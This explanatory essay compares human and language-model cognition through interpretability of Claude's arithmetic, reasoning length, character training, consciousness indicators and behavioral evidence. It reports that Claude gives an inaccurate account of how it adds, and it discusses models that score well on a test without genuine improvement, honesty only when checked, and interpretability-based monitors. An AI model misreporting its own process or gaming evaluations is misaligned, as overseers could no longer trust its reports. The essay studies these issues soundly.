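Centaur can be useful to researchers even if it doesn't share a mechanism with human minds. In one experiment, people chose between two products that had been rated by four experts of varying reliability. Binz and colleagues asked another AI model to suggest a strategy that would explain the choices. The suggested strategy was to count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert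 liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to understand. Centaur helped the researchers find this explanation without itself explaining the choices, much as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

### How Claude adds

Researchers had to infer Centaur's process from the outside, but they have looked inside a model doing addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the two parallel paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of 30 million "features", units that often stand for a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced which.

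On the rough path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Like many people, the model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits.

The researchers found the same features behind the model's answer in the conversation where it claimed to have carried the 1. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain by simulating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process of adjusting weights. The model therefore gave a human-like explanation even though researchers know that its process differs from the human one.

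But the model does have a general ability to add, even though it misdescribes that ability. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement, or the year of a journal volume from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature does the arithmetic.

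People also misreport how they reach their answers, so an inaccurate explanation does not by itself distinguish a model from a person. But an accurate-sounding explanation is weaker evidence of the method used when it comes from a model. A child who describes carrying the 1 has probably learned to do it, whereas a language model could have learned the description from millions of worked examples without using the method.

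### Thinking time

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of this text predicts how long people take on the same problems. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the published comparison used seven tasks and the model DeepSeek-R1. The average correlation between text length and the time people took was 0.57 across problems within a task and 0.97 across tasks.

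The larger figure is based on only seven points, one for each task. MIT News reports that the kinds of problem that require the most processing from the models also take people time, which fairly describes that comparison. Within a task, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation.

The study drew three published objections:

- Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote lengthy reasoning even for "2 + 2", and that telling it to try harder barely affected its accuracy on most tasks. They suspect that the length reflects a learned habit of wordiness.
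- Hu argued that the written steps may help the model reach an answer without faithfully describing the computation.
- Marin Dujmović compared the situation to a bird and a car, whose behavior could correlate although they move by entirely different means.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real but holds at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, people and models face the same problems and spend more effort on the harder ones, but they need not take the same steps. This is a much weaker claim than that the models think as people do. According to the McGovern Institute, the researchers think the models' actual computation probably takes place in an abstract, non-linguistic form, since the written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

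Hu and Wang tested whether the match changes when users ask for more or less reasoning. They used two open models, three effort settings and six of the tasks. The correlations with human times hardly changed, which Hu and Wang take as support for a stable match that training produced. But the settings also hardly changed the length of the reasoning, especially in arithmetic. Hu and Wang had stated before the analysis that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the settings failed to change the amount of reasoning. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did.

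Their other test is more useful. It compared sums that differed in one respect, such as whether they had two or three numbers or whether they required a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons the models wrote more for the harder version, though the comparisons weren't all independent, since the three effort settings gave similar results. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, which plain wordiness wouldn't explain.

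Imitation of human text is also a less convincing explanation here than it was for Claude's account of its arithmetic. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which smaller models learned by copying the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models kept the form of extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models, which had learned through reinforcement for correct answers. If imitation produced the match, the smaller models should have matched human times about as well as the larger ones.

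The problem itself is a better candidate for the common cause. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two by almost any method, so people and machines will both slow down even if they have nothing else in common. To find a shared algorithm, researchers need problems whose relative difficulty depends on the method used. The carry result is a small step in that direction. There is also evidence of a difference between people and the models. On some visual puzzles, people's successful attempts last longer than their failed ones after adjusting for difficulty, whereas the models write more when they fail. A longer attempt seems to reflect progress in people but more often means that a model is stuck.

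### Whether a trained character carries over

We expect a person's character to show in many situations. If someone returns a lost wallet, we think they will probably also keep a promise, because we assume one trait lies behind both acts. AI companies train their models toward a particular character, and if the analogy with humans holds, this training will carry over to situations it never covered.

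In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report some results that fit this prediction. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Misbehavior then fell almost to zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

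Another of their results counts against the analogy. Models trained directly on cases like those in the test scored better on it but did not improve in separate audits. Someone who saw only the test scores might have thought the models had a better character, when they had learned something much narrower. A good score after closely matched training therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 for a general trait, since a narrow habit would also produce it. If training a model to advise others well also improves its own conduct, that is better evidence, because a narrow habit of giving good advice would not predict the improvement.

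In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a less encouraging overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May experiments, which found that some kinds of training transfer much better than others. But it means that nobody should assume training will transfer in an AI just because it would naturally do so in a person.

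People are also less consistent than the analogy implies. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating in one situation only weakly predicted cheating in another. But psychologists have a century of data on which human traits carry over, and how far. Researchers studying language models have to measure this separately for each kind of training, and perhaps for each new model.

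### Indicators of consciousness

The problem of imitation is most serious for consciousness, because the usual evidence is what people say about their experience. A language model is trained on many descriptions of pain, color and boredom, and can produce more of them whether or not it feels anything. It can also reproduce the behavioral markers of consciousness that researchers use with animals, if its training text describes the behavior.

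*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends looking at how a system works instead of what it says. It derives 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious when it enters a store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to many specialized systems. The indicators for this theory include the specialized systems, the store's limited capacity and the broadcast. The report concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators. Their 2025 paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, presents the method as a way to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

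This largely avoids the objection about mimicry, because training on human text teaches a model to write that it has a single stream of attention but doesn't automatically give it a bottleneck. The approach depends instead on two assumptions. One is that at least one of the theories is roughly right. The other is computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt this view as a working hypothesis.

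These assumptions limit how much the indicators can show. Suppose someone has 0.5 confidence in functionalism and, if it is true, 0.3 confidence that global workspace theory is correct. Even if they were certain that a system met every requirement of the theory, that theory would contribute only 0.15 to their confidence that the system is conscious. Other theories could add to this, but if the person thinks a machine could not be conscious unless functionalism is true, the total can't exceed 0.5.

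Theories of consciousness come from studies of people and other animals, so it is hard to tell whether they apply to AI. If global workspace theory is right, everyone who reports being conscious has a workspace-like arrangement in the brain, but they all also have living cells, a body and a metabolism. Studies that compare conscious and unconscious processing in people can show which brain processes make the difference, but not whether those processes would be enough for consciousness without these shared features.

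A loose definition of "broadcast" would cover any program in which many parts read from the same memory, while a strict one might require the timing and feedback found in cortex. The indicators are evidence only if they are defined at the level of detail at which the theory has support, and consciousness researchers disagree about what that level is.

### Does behavior count without a theory?

Some critics of AI propose a general rule that success on a behavioral test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretical feature that makes the success meaningful. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in work by Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus, among others. For Bender and Koller, the feature is a connection between words and the things they refer to, while for Marcus it is the right kind of symbolic representation.

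Rushing translates the rule into probabilities. Let *H* be the claim that the system has the ability, *E* its success on the test and *A* the presence of the feature. The rule then has four parts:

1. *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*). Success alone changes nothing.
2. *P*(*H* | *E*, *A*) > *P*(*H* | *A*). If the feature is present, success counts in favor of the ability.
3. *P*(*H* | not *E*, not *A*) < *P*(*H* | not *A*). If the feature is absent, failure counts against it.
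4. *P*(*H* | *E*, *A*) > *P*(*H* | *E*). Given success, learning that the feature is present makes the ability more likely.

Each part sounds reasonable, but Rushing proves that together they imply *P*(*A* | not *E*) > *P*(*A* | *E*). In other words, a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. The following invented figures satisfy all four conditions:

| | System passes | System fails |
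|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability if the feature is present | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of the ability if the feature is absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the feature is present | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall chance of the ability | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Passing makes the ability more likely whether the feature is present or absent. The overall chance of the ability can therefore stay at 0.4 only if the feature becomes less likely after a pass. As Rushing points out, a trash can that fails to answer our questions would then be more likely to have meaningful symbols than we had thought. The critics believe the reverse, since they think the feature helps to produce the behavior.

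It wouldn't help a critic to say that a system without the feature can't have the ability at all. That would put zeros in the table's second row, but success would still have to make the feature less likely for the overall chance to stay the same.

The rule works if one applies it only when one already knows that the feature is absent. Someone who is certain that understanding requires a connection between words and the world, and that a language model's words have none, can consistently ignore how well the model answers questions. Bender and Koller may mean something closer to this. But then the argument rests entirely on those two claims, and anyone who is unsure of either should treat the model's behavior as some evidence of understanding.

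Rushing also rejects a weaker rule, on which success is very slight evidence. Let ε be the small increase in confidence that success brings. Then

*P*(*H* | *E*) − *P*(*H* | not *E*) = ε / *P*(not *E*).

If failure is common, the right side is close to zero, so success and failure lead to nearly the same confidence. Rushing argues that in most such cases failure will again support the feature. If the right side is not close to zero, failure must be very rare, so sophisticated behavior would be common.

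This second argument is less convincing. Suppose a system that passes has a 2% chance of having the feature, a system that fails has a 1% chance, and the ability is very unlikely without the feature. Passing is then slight evidence for the ability and also evidence for the feature, which is not absurd. The weak rule is consistent for anyone who starts with good reason to think the feature is rare, but it is not a good rule for someone who has no idea how rare the feature is.

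Rushing proposes dropping the rule and comparing theories of how the behavior could arise. Confidence in an ability should be an average over those theories, weighted by how probable each one is. Surprising behavior should also change those probabilities. If a system lacks a feature that a theory treats as essential but keeps doing what the theory rules out, the theory may be wrong about what is essential, perhaps even in people.

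It is a mistake to deny that a system has an ability just because its mechanism is not human. Deep Blue played chess and Claude can add, though neither does so the way a person does. A system has abilities like these if it gets the right results across a wide enough range of cases. An unfamiliar mechanism is a reason to check that range. Some Go programs, for example, play at a superhuman level but lose to a strategy that exploits a gap in what they learned.

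Other claims do depend on the process. A system that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check is not honest, however good its record, and a system that writes about pain does not necessarily feel any. For these claims, evidence of a different mechanism may show that the human description is wrong. The linguist and computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, whom Rushing quotes, says that until researchers understand how language models work, they can't assert that the internal processing resembles ours or that it doesn't.

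### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test whether a description of human thinking also fits a language model by intervening on the model's internal activity. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

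Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, which they had found by asking about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Geiger and colleagues require this kind of swap for a shared algorithm, and it is much better evidence of an intermediate step than anything the model could write about its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the human description was correct but incomplete.

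The researchers also found signs of planning. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were already active, and suppressing them changed the ending. Many people had assumed that language models only improvise, since they produce one word at a time. The human analogy was more accurate here, at least for the roughly half of the poems in which the researchers found such features.

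These methods still have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases. Their readable substitute for the original network reproduces it imperfectly. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. The researchers check their conclusions by intervening in the original network, but an intervention can have effects through routes that the tracing missed.

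Even a perfect recording would leave some freedom of interpretation. Geiger and colleagues describe an alternative to the circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs match and then compares the answers. The alternative computes the final answer from all four inputs at once and separately checks only the first pair. The final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second, so an interpreter can define a new variable for that result even though the system never checks the second pair by itself. With suitable definitions of what counts as an intervention, the alternative translates exactly into the original circuit. Researchers looking for a human-like step may therefore be able to construct one, so they need independent reasons for dividing the system up as they do.

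In his December 2026 update, Jack Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and that his team has moved toward tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. The tools also bring back some of the original problem, because they can produce a plausible human story that the network doesn't follow. Researchers can check such a description with the method that worked for Dallas, by changing the state it mentions and seeing whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.
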